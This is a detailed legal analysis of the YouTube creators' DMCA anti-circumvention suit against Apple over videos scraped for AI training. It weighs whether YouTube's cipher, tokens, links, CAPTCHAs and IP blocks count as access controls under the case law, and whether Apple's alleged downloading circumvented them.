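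In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit applied the definition to software that players never saw. Blizzard's Warden program had two parts. One scanned the memory of a player's computer before the computer could connect to the game's servers, and refused the connection if it found a bot. The other ran periodically during play and ejected anyone whose computer was running code associated with known bots. Although players did nothing for either scan, the court held that Warden required a process, because a player's computer had to pass the first scan to get in and keep reporting on its memory to stay in. Ted Entertainment points out that Judge Birotte reached the same conclusion about YouTube in the creators' suit against Snap.

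But a measure must require something to control access, even if only from a machine. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) dismissed a section 1201(a) claim against OpenAI because the measure at issue required nothing. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and CNET, had put robots.txt files on its websites to list the pages that automated crawlers should not visit, and it alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored them. Stein compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, since a crawler can disregard them and reach the page without applying any information or process.

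Ziff Davis had cited *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, a 2007 Pennsylvania case in which a robots.txt file counted as an access control. Stein explained that the file in that case stopped people from viewing an old website through the Wayback Machine, an online archive. A robots.txt file is therefore only a request unless a server enforces it, in which case it can block access.

Apple cites the OpenAI ruling, but the comparison mostly helps the creators. Unlike robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore and still get the page, the rolling cipher allegedly prevents a program that ignores it from getting the video.

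Neither side argues that watching advertisements is the required process. Apple notes that the creators do not allege that any of the five measures affects how YouTube delivers ads.

### Whether every viewer has to meet the measure

Unlike the other three measures, CAPTCHA challenges and IP blocks affect only some traffic. Apple compares such measures to a transition lens, which darkens in sunlight, because access starts out open and may never be restricted.

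Apple cites Marybeth Peters's 1997 testimony to Congress that the "ordinary course" requirement excludes technologies that control access by accident or "only when used in an unusual way". Apple treats scraping as the unusual use. But Peters was describing unusual uses of the technology, and stopping a bot is a normal use of a bot detector. The definition also refers to the ordinary course of the measure's operation, not of a typical viewer's visit. The creators compare the measures to a burglar alarm, which is working normally when it stays silent for the homeowner.

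*MDY* helps the creators more. The Ninth Circuit held that an access control may block access at the start or revoke it after a later check. That is hard to reconcile with Apple's argument that a measure affecting only "continued access" cannot qualify. But Warden, the measure in *MDY*, scanned every player's computer, so the decision does not establish that a measure can qualify when most people never have to supply anything.

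Several trial courts in California have treated CAPTCHAs as access controls. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a dispute over automated ticket-buying software, the judge reasoned that a CAPTCHA requires a visitor to apply information before reaching the copyrighted page. Judges followed that reasoning in *Craigslist v. Naturemarket* (2010) and in another Ticketmaster case in 2018. These rulings help the creators but are not decisive. Ticketmaster's test was a routine step in buying tickets, so the judge in the 2007 case did not have to consider a test that appears only when a visitor looks suspicious.

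The decision that most helps Apple on this question is *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), from a federal court in Indiana. CouponCabin, a coupon website, found its content on competitors' sites and hired a security company to block the internet service providers that the competitors seemed to use most. The competitors switched to servers that CouponCabin had not blocked. The judge dismissed the section 1201(a) claim because the site remained open to everyone whose server or provider was not blocked.

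The creators say CouponCabin lost because its measure was plainly ineffective, not because IP blocking can never qualify. That distinction is weak, because every block list leaves a site open to people who are not on it. If the measure failed only because the competitors got around it, the decision also conflicts with *MDY*, under which a measure does not have to be circumvention-proof. The creators would do better to argue that the Indiana judge was wrong, since his ruling does not bind a California court.

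The Copyright Office took a view close to Apple's in October 2024, when it advised against an exemption for researchers who test generative AI systems. Some of those researchers had switched IP addresses to get around rate limits. In a passage that Apple quotes, the Office concluded that such measures "require that users refrain from" certain conduct, rather than requiring information, a process or a treatment. It also thought that switching addresses was probably not circumvention.

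Ted Entertainment replies that the Office qualified its view of IP rotation, citing "the thin record before the Office". That is a good reason not to treat the report as a finding about YouTube. But the Office's main point is that a visitor satisfies a rate limit by making fewer requests, not by supplying anything, and more evidence about how a site enforces the limit would not necessarily change that. A court doesn't have to follow the Office, but it would have to address this point.

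### Google's SearchGuard in two courts

In July 2026, two federal judges ruled eleven days apart on SearchGuard, a system that Google launched in January 2025 to keep automated programs out of its search results. SearchGuard sends a challenge in JavaScript, a programming language that browsers run, to any source it does not recognize. A person's browser completes the challenge without the person noticing, but most automated programs cannot, and SearchGuard blocks them. The plaintiffs in both lawsuits accuse SerpApi, a Texas company that sells search data, of getting past SearchGuard.

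In *Google v. SerpApi*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California dismissed Google's claims on 20 July. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google’s DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026) quotes her two grounds:

- Some search results contain no copyrighted content. When SearchGuard guards those, it does not control access to a copyrighted work, so she dismissed that part of the case permanently.
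- Other results include a copyrighted item, such as a licensed image in the information box that Google calls a Knowledge Panel. Google had not alleged facts suggesting that SearchGuard protects these items with their owners' authority. She dismissed this part too, but let Google try again.

Gonzalez Rogers did not hold that a measure aimed at bots can never control access. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), she rejected SerpApi's arguments that it had not circumvented SearchGuard and that only copyright owners and their exclusive licensees may sue. After Google amended its complaint, SerpApi (2026) moved to dismiss again on 24 August, arguing that Google still had not plausibly alleged that any copyright owner authorized SearchGuard.

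On 31 July, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's DMCA claims over the same system proceed. Google displays Reddit content in its search results under a licensing agreement. Reddit accuses SerpApi of supplying a tool that gets past SearchGuard to reach this content, and the AI search company Perplexity of using that tool.

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a measure cannot control access if it leaves the same content open to human users. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* reports that Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house for its residents but not for other visitors. The creators quote his description of it as a gate that "in the ordinary course, can be opened only by human users". The lock comparison is a little generous to Reddit, since Google's search page is open to every person on the internet, not just a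 few residents. But it does answer Apple's claim that a measure has to stop everyone.

Apple cites the *Nimmer* treatise for the opposite view, that the DMCA "affords no protection to technologies designed to discriminate between categories of users". The creators reply that this part of the treatise concerns the narrow situation where someone uses a valid password that the owner gave to another person.

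Engelmayer also dismissed Reddit's claim under section 1201(b). He held that SearchGuard blocks people from reaching content and does not limit what they do with it afterwards. Apple argues the opposite about YouTube's CAPTCHA and IP measures, describing them as "house rules" for people who already have access.

The judges differed most clearly over the copyright owner's authority, though the allegations before them also differed. Google had alleged little more than that it held licenses, while Reddit described the terms of its agreements, including restrictions on use and a duty to protect the content from unauthorized access. Engelmayer held that an owner who broadly authorized measures to control access need not have approved the particular measure used.

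Neither of Google's failures should defeat the creators' claim. The creators are suing over their own videos, which are almost certainly copyrighted, and they allege that they authorized YouTube to protect those videos. They did not choose the rolling cipher or any other measure, but on Engelmayer's reading they did not have to. Their claim would be weaker if a court required owners to approve each technology, because few people who upload a video have heard of a proof-of-origin token. Neither ruling binds Judge Seeborg, although Gonzalez Rogers is the chief judge of his district.

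### Whether an open second route defeats the measure

Apple is right that a measure does not control access to a work if people can reach the same work by a route with no measure on it. The leading case is *Lexmark*. The company's printers ran an authentication sequence, exchanging data with a chip on the toner cartridge to check that the cartridge was approved. Lexmark said this controlled access to the copyrighted program that ran the printer. But anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory without the sequence. The Sixth Circuit compared this to a house with a lock on one door and no lock on the other.

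The Ninth Circuit adopted this reasoning in *MDY* and found that Warden controlled access to only part of World of Warcraft. The game's code and its individual images and sounds were on each player's computer, and a player could open them without connecting to Blizzard's servers, so Warden did not control access to them. Warden did control access to the live game, with its changing scenes and other players, because that existed only for people connected to the servers.

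Apple quotes the part of this ruling that went against Blizzard. To decide whether that part or the other applies to YouTube, a court has to identify which route to the videos the measure leaves open. Apple proposes two routes, the free stream and the stored file.

On the creators' account, the free stream doesn't bypass YouTube's protections, because every viewer's player has to satisfy the cipher, the links and the tokens. In *Lexmark*, by contrast, a person could read the printer's memory without going through the authentication sequence. YouTube's viewers are more like the players in *MDY v. Blizzard*, whose computers had to pass a scan they did not see before they could enter the live game.

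The stored file would be a real second route if anyone could download it without encountering the measures. Apple says YouTube works this way and cites *Digital Drilling Data Systems v. Petrolink Services* (2020), in which the Fifth Circuit found no access control partly because the data was stored in an open database file. The creators expressly deny in their complaint that YouTube works this way, and Judge Seeborg had to accept their account in October.

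Discovery could change the answer. If Apple shows that YouTube's servers sent these videos to anyone who had a fixed address, *Lexmark* and *MDY* would probably defeat the claim as it concerns the cipher, links and tokens. If YouTube's software for phones or televisions could fetch the files without the cipher, Apple could also argue that the cipher controlled only one route to them. The creators allege that there was no route around the cipher, because it applies to every request.

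A route also has to be open to the person in question. SerpApi and Perplexity treated Google's results as open because human users could reach them, but their software did not have the same access. *CouponCabin* is harder to reconcile with this, because the judge counted access by unblocked visitors against the measure.

### The comparison with computer trespass

Apple also draws on cases about the federal anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a license-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated that law, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper purpose did not change that. It compared computer access to a gate that is either up or down.

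The next year, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view. The court thought a public website probably has no gate to lift or lower. LinkedIn's attempts to block automated traffic, as YouTube allegedly does, did not change the result. If section 1201(a) worked the same way, Apple would have a strong argument that a bot detector on a public site does not control access.

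Apple connects the two laws through a Senate report that cites the anti-hacking law while explaining the DMCA. But the Ninth Circuit kept them apart in *VidAngel*. There is good reason to do so, because the anti-hacking law concerns permission to use a computer, while section 1201(a) concerns the copyright owner's permission to get past the measure.

The gate analogy does not clearly favor Apple. Apple says the gate is open to everyone who uses YouTube's player. On the creators' account, it is closed until the player presents a signature and a token, and then it opens too quickly for the viewer to notice.

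### The five measures, from strongest to weakest

The creators need only one measure that meets the definition and that Apple circumvented. In early October, a California judge let the same creators' suit against ByteDance continue after finding it plausible that the company had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Judge Seeborg must also have found it plausible that at least one measure qualified, because he let the creators' only claim against Apple proceed. The creators defend the measures one by one in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2026), a brief in their suit against OpenAI. The court in that case has scheduled a hearing for 17 December 2026.

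The rolling cipher is the strongest candidate for a measure that effectively controls access. Transforming a signature is a process in the ordinary sense, and the creators allege that it comes before every playback, as Warden's first scan came before every connection. Apple objects that the cipher only helps YouTube's player connect one address to another. Even if that is accurate, the cipher controls access if YouTube delivers no video without it. The creators' main risk is factual, because YouTube may not have scrambled signatures for every video at the time of the alleged downloads.

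Proof-of-origin tokens come next. They may fit the definition even better than the cipher does, because a token is a credential that a program presents to gain access. But the creators allege that YouTube either denies or degrades a request with a bad token. If the usual result is a slower or lower-quality video, the token controls quality, not access. YouTube's server records could show which result is more common, and depending on the answer, the tokens could belong at the top of the list or well down it.

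Session-bound links also apply to everyone. A browser has to supply an address to reach any web page, and nobody thinks an ordinary address is an access control, but YouTube's server also checks that each link is current and belongs to the right session. That check requires information, although the requirement is easy to meet because YouTube issues a fresh link whenever its player needs one. A court is more likely to accept the links as part of a system that includes the cipher than as a barrier on their own.

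CAPTCHA challenges have the most case law supporting them, and they most obviously require information. They rank fourth because YouTube shows them mainly to suspicious traffic, so a court would have to prefer Engelmayer's reasoning to the *CouponCabin* judge's. They also matter only if the alleged downloads triggered one. The creators allege that scraping on this scale necessarily does, but they have not yet produced evidence that Apple received any challenge.

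IP blocking and rate limits are the weakest of the measures the creators cite. The creators allege that YouTube checks a visitor's internet address, which is a kind of information, before serving anything. But every computer sends its address with every request because the server needs to know where to reply, so the check requires nothing extra from the visitor. YouTube blocks visitors for having made too many requests, and the Copyright Office's objection applies directly to that. Warden's later scans offer the creators some support, since Warden also ejected people for what it detected. But Warden made each player's computer report on its memory, which the computer would not otherwise have done.

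Gonzalez Rogers's ruling gives Apple another argument about IP blocking. She looked for facts suggesting that Google put SearchGuard in place to control access to copyrighted items. Apple could argue that IP blocking has a different purpose, because YouTube would presumably limit heavy traffic to protect its servers even if every video were in the public domain.

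## What counts as circumventing

Even if YouTube's measures control access, the creators must also show that Apple circumvented at least one of them. Loeb & Loeb explained that the record labels suing the AI music company Udio had to plead the same two points separately. Apple's third argument for dismissal is that, by the creators' own account, its software either never encountered the measures or met their requirements.

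### How broadly to read "avoid" and "bypass"

Section 1201(a)(3)(A) lists descrambling and decrypting a work as forms of circumvention, then adds broader verbs after the word "otherwise", including "avoid" and "bypass". Ted Entertainment argues that solving the rolling cipher descrambles or decrypts a work. That is a stretch, because the scrambled signature is not the work. The creators have a stronger argument under "avoid" and "bypass", the verbs they rely on in the claim itself.

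Apple reads "avoid" and "bypass" narrowly, under the principle that a word is known by the company it keeps. It cites *Yates v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a law against destroying a "record, document, or tangible object" did not cover undersized fish thrown off a boat. Apple argues that because "avoid" and "bypass" follow "descramble" and "decrypt", they must mean an affirmative act of the same kind. It adds that Congress left descrambling and decrypting out of the matching definition in section 1201(b), so including them in section 1201(a) must change what circumvention means there.

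Two New York rulings support Apple's reading. In *DISH Network v. World Cable* (2012), a federal judge wrote that a person circumvents a measure only when he "affirmatively performs an action that disables or voids the measure". Another judge repeated the phrase in *LivePerson v. 24/7 Customer* (2015).

The word "otherwise" is a problem for Apple because it introduces ways of circumventing a measure other than descrambling and decrypting. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit also drew nearly the opposite lesson from those two examples, treating them as a sign that section 1201(a) covers people who don't infringe copyright. After Blizzard's Warden software began catching players who used Glider, MDY changed Glider to avoid detection. MDY lost even though Glider did not descramble or decrypt anything, which doesn't fit Apple's reading well.

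Apple is right that circumvention requires some act against the measure. In the OpenAI case, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) held that a crawler does not circumvent a robots.txt file by disregarding it, and this holding was a separate reason for dismissing the claim. If "avoid" covered every way of reaching a work without encountering a measure, it would be like holding someone liable for entering a building through an unlocked side door instead of trying the front door. The creators don't need such a broad reading, because everything they accuse Apple of doing is deliberate.

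### The four acts the creators allege

The creators allege that Apple used a descrambling tool, changed its internet address to escape blocks, renewed expiring links automatically, and reused or imitated the tokens that YouTube's player produces. Because the statute treats these acts differently, a court could find that only some of them are circumvention.

The most important allegation concerns the download tool. In their original complaint, the creators say that yt-dlp or a similar program reproduces YouTube's own transformation of the scrambled signature, then retrieves the file without YouTube's player. Apple replies that such a tool would only reveal a file's address, and that it had no reason to use one because Panda-70M already listed the addresses. But the dataset almost certainly lists the addresses of YouTube pages rather than video files, and if so, Apple's reply fails.

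Apple's better reply is that the creators themselves say the tool generates "valid" requests, and a correct signature is correct no matter which program computed it. But DeCSS, the program in *Corley*, also used correct keys, which its makers had taken from a licensed player, to decrypt DVDs in the way the discs were designed to be decrypted. The courts still treated this as circumvention. Decryption always works by applying the right key, so if supplying a correct key or signature always counted as complying with a measure, Congress's own example of circumvention, decrypting a work, would cover almost nothing.

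The creators allege that Apple rotated through many internet addresses, probably using virtual machines (simulated computers), so that when YouTube blocked one address it could continue downloading from another. In the amended complaint, which Ted Entertainment quotes, they call each change "an affirmative technological act" and compare it to returning to a checkpoint "in a fresh disguise". Apple answers that this comparison undermines their claim, because on these facts it presented itself as any user would and YouTube let it in. It also says that a company cannot have defeated a CAPTCHA challenge it never saw.

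A visitor who pretends to be a hundred visitors, instead of slowing down to comply with a rate limit, can naturally be said to "avoid" the limit. But the creators would find this act hard to rely on because the measure involved, IP blocking, is the weakest of their five access controls. The Copyright Office's doubts about address switching, which Apple cites, make it even harder.

The allegation that Apple renewed links is the weakest, because a renewed link works as intended, as Apple says, and YouTube's own player also renews links. The creators reply that Apple's software renewed its access at machine speed, outside ordinary playback, by copying or extracting values that only the player should produce. If so, the copying or extraction matters more than the renewal, since requesting and receiving a new link is probably not circumvention by itself.

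The creators are vaguest about the tokens. In Ted Entertainment's original complaint, they say that automated tools must "extract, replicate, or reuse" the values that YouTube's servers check, and in August they added that Apple "spoofed" these values. Apple focuses on reuse and argues that a reused token is genuine because YouTube issued it. The creators answer that YouTube never gave Apple a token and that Apple was "reverse-engineering the lock to forge a key". The difference between replicating and reusing a token matters because a replicated token is counterfeit, but one reused in the wrong place is still genuine, and several courts have held that using a genuine credential is not circumvention.

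### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

The earliest of these cases is *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), the New York ruling in which Judge Buchwald also rejected an infringement claim on registration grounds. I.M.S. ran an online service for tracking magazine advertising. A competitor logged in with a password that I.M.S. had issued to someone else and copied material from the service. Buchwald held that the competitor had bypassed I.M.S.'s permission, not its technological measure. Ted Entertainment describes the password as obtained from I.M.S., which leaves out the third party and makes the case look easier to distinguish than it is.

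In *World Cable*, DISH, a satellite television company, accused the defendants of tricking it into providing service and then reselling its programs. The judge compared this to "lying to convince the Plaintiffs to open the door" and taking what was in the room. He said the scheme might break other laws but did not violate the DMCA, because the defendants had used DISH's system as DISH designed it to work.

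In *Adobe v. A&S Electronics* (2015), Adobe accused a reseller of distributing genuine serial numbers for its software without permission. Judge Armstrong of the Northern District of California, where the creators are suing Apple, dismissed the section 1201(a) claim and did not let Adobe amend it. A Georgia court had gone further in 2011, reasoning that even a thief with a stolen house key uses the lock as its maker intended.

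These rulings have the practical advantage of keeping the DMCA from turning every shared streaming password into a federal violation. Their weakness is that the definition covers avoiding or bypassing a measure without the owner's authority, even if the measure worked normally. A password is supposed to keep out people who have no right to use it.

Two other rulings from the Northern District of California take that view. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a company sold software that copied DVDs using genuine keys. The judge held that the software bypassed the encryption because only licensed players had authority to use the keys. In *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), another judge allowed a claim over the unauthorized use of passwords to proceed. Apple calls courts that disagree with *Adobe* "a distinct minority", but trial courts do not bind one another, so Judge Seeborg was free to choose either view.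 Neither side cites *321 Studios* in its brief, although its facts are closer to YouTube's player than those of a password case.

A borrowed key, a forged key and a disguise show how far the credential cases can help Apple:

| Example | Closest allegation | Is it circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed key: a person uses a real key that the owner gave to someone else | Reusing a token that YouTube's player generated | No under *I.M.S.* and *Adobe*; probably yes under *321 Studios* |
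| Forged key: a person studies the lock and makes a key that fits | Solving the rolling cipher, or imitating a token, outside the player | Probably yes |
| Disguise: a guard turns a person away, and the person returns looking like someone else | Changing internet addresses after a block | Unsettled |

Apple has little authority for treating a YouTube signature that a program works out for itself as a valid key. In *I.M.S.* and *Adobe*, the owner had issued the credential to somebody. Apple itself contrasts "a valid key purchased secondhand" with a lock-picking set, and such a program is closer to the lock-picking set. Apple's best response is that the signature isn't forged, because YouTube sends every browser the routine for solving the cipher.

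The borrowed-key analogy also fits a reused token imperfectly. A borrowed password still shows that its user knows a secret, but a proof-of-origin token is supposed to show that a request came from YouTube's player, which is false when another program presents it.

Apple's attempt to distinguish *Google v. SerpApi* further weakens its position. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested in that case that "misrepresenting the device, software, or location" behind a search could be circumvention, although she dismissed the claim for other reasons. Apple notes that SerpApi allegedly took an authorization that one browser had obtained and gave it to others. The creators accuse Apple of doing something very similar with YouTube's tokens.

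Disguises are harder to classify. *World Cable* suggests that deception is not circumvention, but the defendants there allegedly deceived a company into switching on a service, whereas fooling an automated check defeats the technology directly. In *Streambox*, a program pretended to be RealNetworks' player, and the judge found that it probably circumvented the server's check. Glider also worked by hiding that it was a bot.

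An internet address is a poor form of identification, though. A person's address changes when their phone switches from Wi-Fi to a mobile network, and a whole office may share one address. Someone who uses a new address is therefore not pretending to be a new person in the way that someone who sends a false token is pretending to be YouTube's player. The creators would have a better case if Apple's software changed addresses in response to blocks than if it spread the work over many machines from the start.

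### Whose permission counts

Circumvention requires acting "without the authority of the copyright owner". The creators own the videos, but YouTube built and runs the measures. The statute refers only to the owner, so YouTube's objection alone does not make scraping circumvention. A creator who loses the original of a video and uses yt-dlp to get it back from YouTube may have broken YouTube's terms but has not circumvented anything under section 1201(a), at least if no one else owns part of the video.

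Apple could not defend itself merely by showing that YouTube tolerated its downloads. It would have to show that the creators had agreed to them, or that YouTube had the right to agree on the creators' behalf.

In Ted Entertainment's original complaint, the creators say that neither they nor YouTube consented to Apple's scraping. They sometimes fail to distinguish their own permission from YouTube's, for example by describing the measures as requiring processes applied "with YouTube's authorization". This probably does them little harm, because each of them also denies giving Apple permission and can testify to that.

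Apple points to the license that creators give every YouTube user, but that license covers only viewing through YouTube. Apple would need evidence of a broader permission.

YouTube's public statements are unlikely to show that Apple had permission to bypass the site's protection measures. The creators quote YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, who told Bloomberg in April 2024 that the site's terms do not allow people to download "transcripts or video bits". Mohan was answering a question about OpenAI, and his statement does not rule out a private agreement between Apple and Google, which owns YouTube. If one exists, the court would have to decide whether the license that creators give YouTube allows it to let another company bypass the measures.

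The creators suing Apple own the copyright in their videos, so on this point they are better placed than the platforms that have brought similar suits. In *dmca 1201*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Dark Helmet object that Reddit sued SerpApi over posts whose copyright belongs to Reddit's users.

### From inference to proof

These legal arguments don't establish what Apple did. The creators infer from Apple's use of Panda-70M that someone downloaded the videos. They also argue from scale, alleging that YouTube would have blocked a single machine with a fixed address "almost immediately" and that the volume of video makes any innocent explanation implausible.

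That was enough in October, when the creators needed only a plausible account. They had more to go on than some other plaintiffs because Apple's researchers had named Panda-70M in their own paper. In a similar suit by three YouTube creators in Seattle, Amazon called the allegations "entirely speculative" because those creators had not linked the company to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

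At trial the creators will have to show that their account is more likely true than not. They may use circumstantial evidence, so they do not need a witness who watched the downloads. The scale of the collection is strong evidence of automation, since nobody collects millions of videos by hand. It is also fairly strong evidence of a tool like yt-dlp, since YouTube does not offer the public a way to export other people's videos in bulk. It is weaker evidence of address rotation, because slower downloading might have stayed below YouTube's limits. It shows almost nothing about whether the software reused real tokens or made false ones, or whether YouTube required tokens at the time.

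Whoever assembled the footage probably took something from each plaintiff. Of the plaintiffs, Matt Fisher has the fewest videos in Panda-70M, with eight. Apple's researchers cut the dataset down to Panda-30M, which suggests that they had footage for at least 30 million of the 70.8 million clips, or about 42%. If they had a random 42% of the source videos, the chance of missing all eight of Fisher's would be about 1%. The sample was probably not quite random, because some videos disappear from YouTube before anyone can download them, but missing all eight would still be very unlikely.

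This calculation doesn't identify who fetched the files, which may be the largest gap in the creators' case. Section 1201(a)(1)(A) prohibits circumventing a measure, not possessing a file that someone else obtained by circumvention. There are several possibilities:

- Apple's own engineers downloaded the videos. Apple would then be responsible for whatever their software did.
- A contractor downloaded them on Apple's instructions. A company is generally responsible for what its agents do on its behalf.
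- A university collaborator downloaded them. Some of the paper's authors were at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Apple's responsibility would depend on who directed the work.
- Apple bought or received a finished collection. The creators might have an infringement claim over Apple's copies, but a circumvention claim would be much harder to sustain unless Apple had arranged the downloading.

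The creators also accuse Snap, which compiled Panda-70M, of scraping YouTube videos, so Snap may have had the footage too. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported that Snap must face those claims in court. Nothing public indicates that Snap passed any files to Apple. But the more companies and laboratories that downloaded the videos on the same list, the easier it would have been for Apple to get a copy from one of them.

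In Ted Entertainment's original complaint, the creators also allege, without giving details, that Apple itself scraped YouTube to build its own datasets. They want discovery to cover any data Apple bought from others. The most obvious candidate for the alleged scraping is the internal collection of 42 million videos that Apple's researchers mentioned in their paper. If Apple's engineers took those videos from YouTube, and the creators' own videos were among them, the creators could have a circumvention claim even if someone else supplied the Panda-70M footage.

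Discovery would have to answer several questions:

| Question | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Who fetched the videos? | Contracts, invoices, file-transfer records, testimony from the researchers | Apple, its contractors and the university |
| Which videos did they fetch? | Lists of downloaded files, with dates | Whoever ran the downloads |
| What software did they use? | Source code, settings and version history | Whoever ran the downloads |
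| Did YouTube block or challenge them? | Error messages, server logs, records of address changes | Whoever ran the downloads, and Google |
| What did YouTube require at the time? | Technical documents and testimony from engineers | Google |
| Did anyone give permission? | Licenses and correspondence | Apple, Google and the creators |

The source code is probably the most useful evidence. It could show whether the software solved the cipher itself, reused a token from a real player or generated a fake one, and whether it changed IP addresses only after being blocked. An error log showing many refused requests followed by successful ones from new addresses would be nearly as useful to the creators. A contract for the purchase of a ready-made set of files would help Apple more than any of its arguments about the word "bypass".

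Google is not a party, so the creators would have to subpoena its records. It may resist describing its defenses in detail because the details would help other scrapers. A court can, however, order the parties to keep them confidential. The alleged downloads took place in 2024 or earlier, and companies routinely delete server logs. If Google no longer has the logs, the creators will depend largely on what Apple and its suppliers kept.

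## What courts have decided about YouTube's measures

By early November 2026, judges had issued at least eleven rulings on claims that someone circumvented YouTube's measures, including Judge Seeborg's on 9 October. None of these judges accepted Apple's main argument, that a video anyone may watch has no access control. But all eleven rulings were based on the parties' allegations, not on evidence of how YouTube works, and some judges expressly put off deciding whether the measures control access.

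### Judge Seeborg's order

In its first motion, Apple summed up its main argument: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key" (quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels*, 2026). Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which challenged the amended complaint, set the hearing for 1 October, and Seeborg ruled on 9 October.

News reports describe only Seeborg's answer to the public-access argument. MediaPost reported the outcome, and the fullest account of his reasoning is in *Apple предстоит суд с авторами видео на YouTube* (2026), a story from the Russian marketing news site Sostav.ru that drew on MediaPost's. According to Sostav.ru, Seeborg disagreed with Apple because YouTube restricts access to videos through its own playback system. He reasoned that getting the videos another way may violate YouTube's technical restrictions and terms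 of use. The court still has to assess the evidence and decide whether Apple broke the law.

If that summary is accurate, breaking YouTube's terms of use is not circumvention, so only the technical restrictions can support the creators' claim. The word "may" suggests that Seeborg left the factual questions open. A translated summary of another news story is not detailed enough to show finer points, such as whether he thinks "access" means receiving a video or obtaining the file.

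If Seeborg had accepted either of Apple's other two arguments, about ordinary viewers and valid credentials, for all five measures, the case would have ended. All three of Apple's arguments must therefore have failed at this stage for at least one measure.

The rolling cipher is the most likely one, but the outcome would have been the same if Seeborg had approved all five measures, or had approved the cipher and said nothing about the rest. He may also have rejected Apple's arguments either as legally wrong or as premature. Apple has little chance of persuading him later on a point he has decided as a matter of law, but a real chance on one he has left to the evidence.

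### The eleven rulings

Ted Entertainment relied on eight decisions in its August brief against Apple. Three more decisions followed, in the creators' suits against ByteDance and Apple and in a separate suit against Runway AI, which makes video-generating models. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reported around the start of November that a New York federal judge had refused to dismiss the Runway suit, a proposed class action over videos posted on YouTube.

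| Case | Court and date | Accused of circumvention | Ruling | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Edland v. Basin Electric* | South Dakota, 21 July 2021 | A power cooperative | Claim proceeds | Judge treated the copying itself as a sign of bypassing |
| *Yout v. RIAA* | Connecticut, 30 September 2022 | Yout, a download site, which was the plaintiff | Yout failed to show that it does not circumvent | Yout appealed |
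| *Cordova v. Huneault* | Northern California, 23 January 2026 | Another YouTuber | Claim proceeds | Defendant may have recorded his screen |
| *Sony Music v. Uncharted Labs* | Southern New York, 15 April 2026 | Udio, an AI music company | Claim proceeds | Access question needs a fuller record |
| *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* | Southern New York, 21 May 2026 | Udio | Claim proceeds | Same as in the Sony case |
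| *UMG Recordings v. Suno* | Massachusetts, 18 August 2026 | Suno, an AI music company | Record labels may add the claim | Access question needs a fuller record |
| *Ted Entertainment v. Snap* | Central California, 19 August 2026 | Snap | Claim proceeds on all five measures | No evidence yet |
| *Justice v. Suno* | Massachusetts, 20 August 2026 | Suno | Claim proceeds | Follows the ruling of 18 August |
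| *Ted Entertainment v. ByteDance* | Northern California, 2 October 2026 | ByteDance | Claim proceeds | Circumvention plausible for "at least some" measures |
| *Ted Entertainment v. Apple* | Northern California, 9 October 2026 | Apple | Claim proceeds | No evidence yet |
| Suit against Runway AI | New York, about the start of November 2026 | Runway AI | Claim proceeds | No evidence yet |

The three rulings most relevant to the case against Apple are *Cordova*, which came from Seeborg's district, and the two earlier decisions in the creators' other suits.

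### Cordova v. Huneault

Cordova accused Huneault of copying his YouTube videos with a ripping tool, a program that downloads videos from a streaming site. According to TechSpot, Huneault's lawyers replied that Cordova could not prove their client had used such a tool, and that Huneault, like many other people, had recorded his screen in the past.

Screen recording would be a good defense to the circumvention claim. But whether Huneault recorded his screen is a question of fact, and Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi had to accept Cordova's account for now. Apple would have trouble using the same defense, since recording three million videos from a screen would be impractical. Apple's equivalent defense would be to show that it got the footage from someone else.

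DeMarchi held that Cordova had adequately alleged measures that effectively control access to his videos. Goldman (2026), in *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive*, quotes her description of the rolling cipher as "designed to prevent unauthorized downloading". McCarthy, who criticized the decision, reported that she did not think it mattered that the public could watch the videos.

Apple says that DeMarchi treated any measure "intended to prevent unauthorized downloading" as an access control, which would leave almost nothing to count as a copy control. The creators answer that she wrote about "measures that restrict access to downloadable files". Their quotation is accurate, but a measure that stops people from downloading a file also keeps them from getting a downloadable file, so her wording still covers most barriers to downloading.

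The creators can avoid this difficulty by relying on their allegation that the cipher applies to viewers as well as downloaders.

### Ted Entertainment v. Snap

Judge Birotte's ruling in the suit against Snap helps the creators most. The plaintiffs and the five measures are the same as in the Apple case, and Snap made Apple's main argument, that the videos are "freely accessible" on YouTube and the measures only restrict downloading. Birotte rejected that argument on 19 August, and the creators quoted his opinion throughout the brief they filed against Apple five days later.

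He described a system that authenticates and authorizes a request in the background before granting access to a video, and can impose further restrictions while someone is watching. He reasoned that these measures control access by ensuring that people reach the videos only through the "permitted channel", YouTube's own streaming system. Like the Ninth Circuit in *VidAngel*, he did not think that an authorized way to watch a work removes its legal protection. He considered it irrelevant that the rolling cipher may also restrict downloading.

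Birotte also answered the argument that Apple makes about ordinary viewers. He held that an access control does not have to be a paywall, a password prompt or anything else that requires the user to act.

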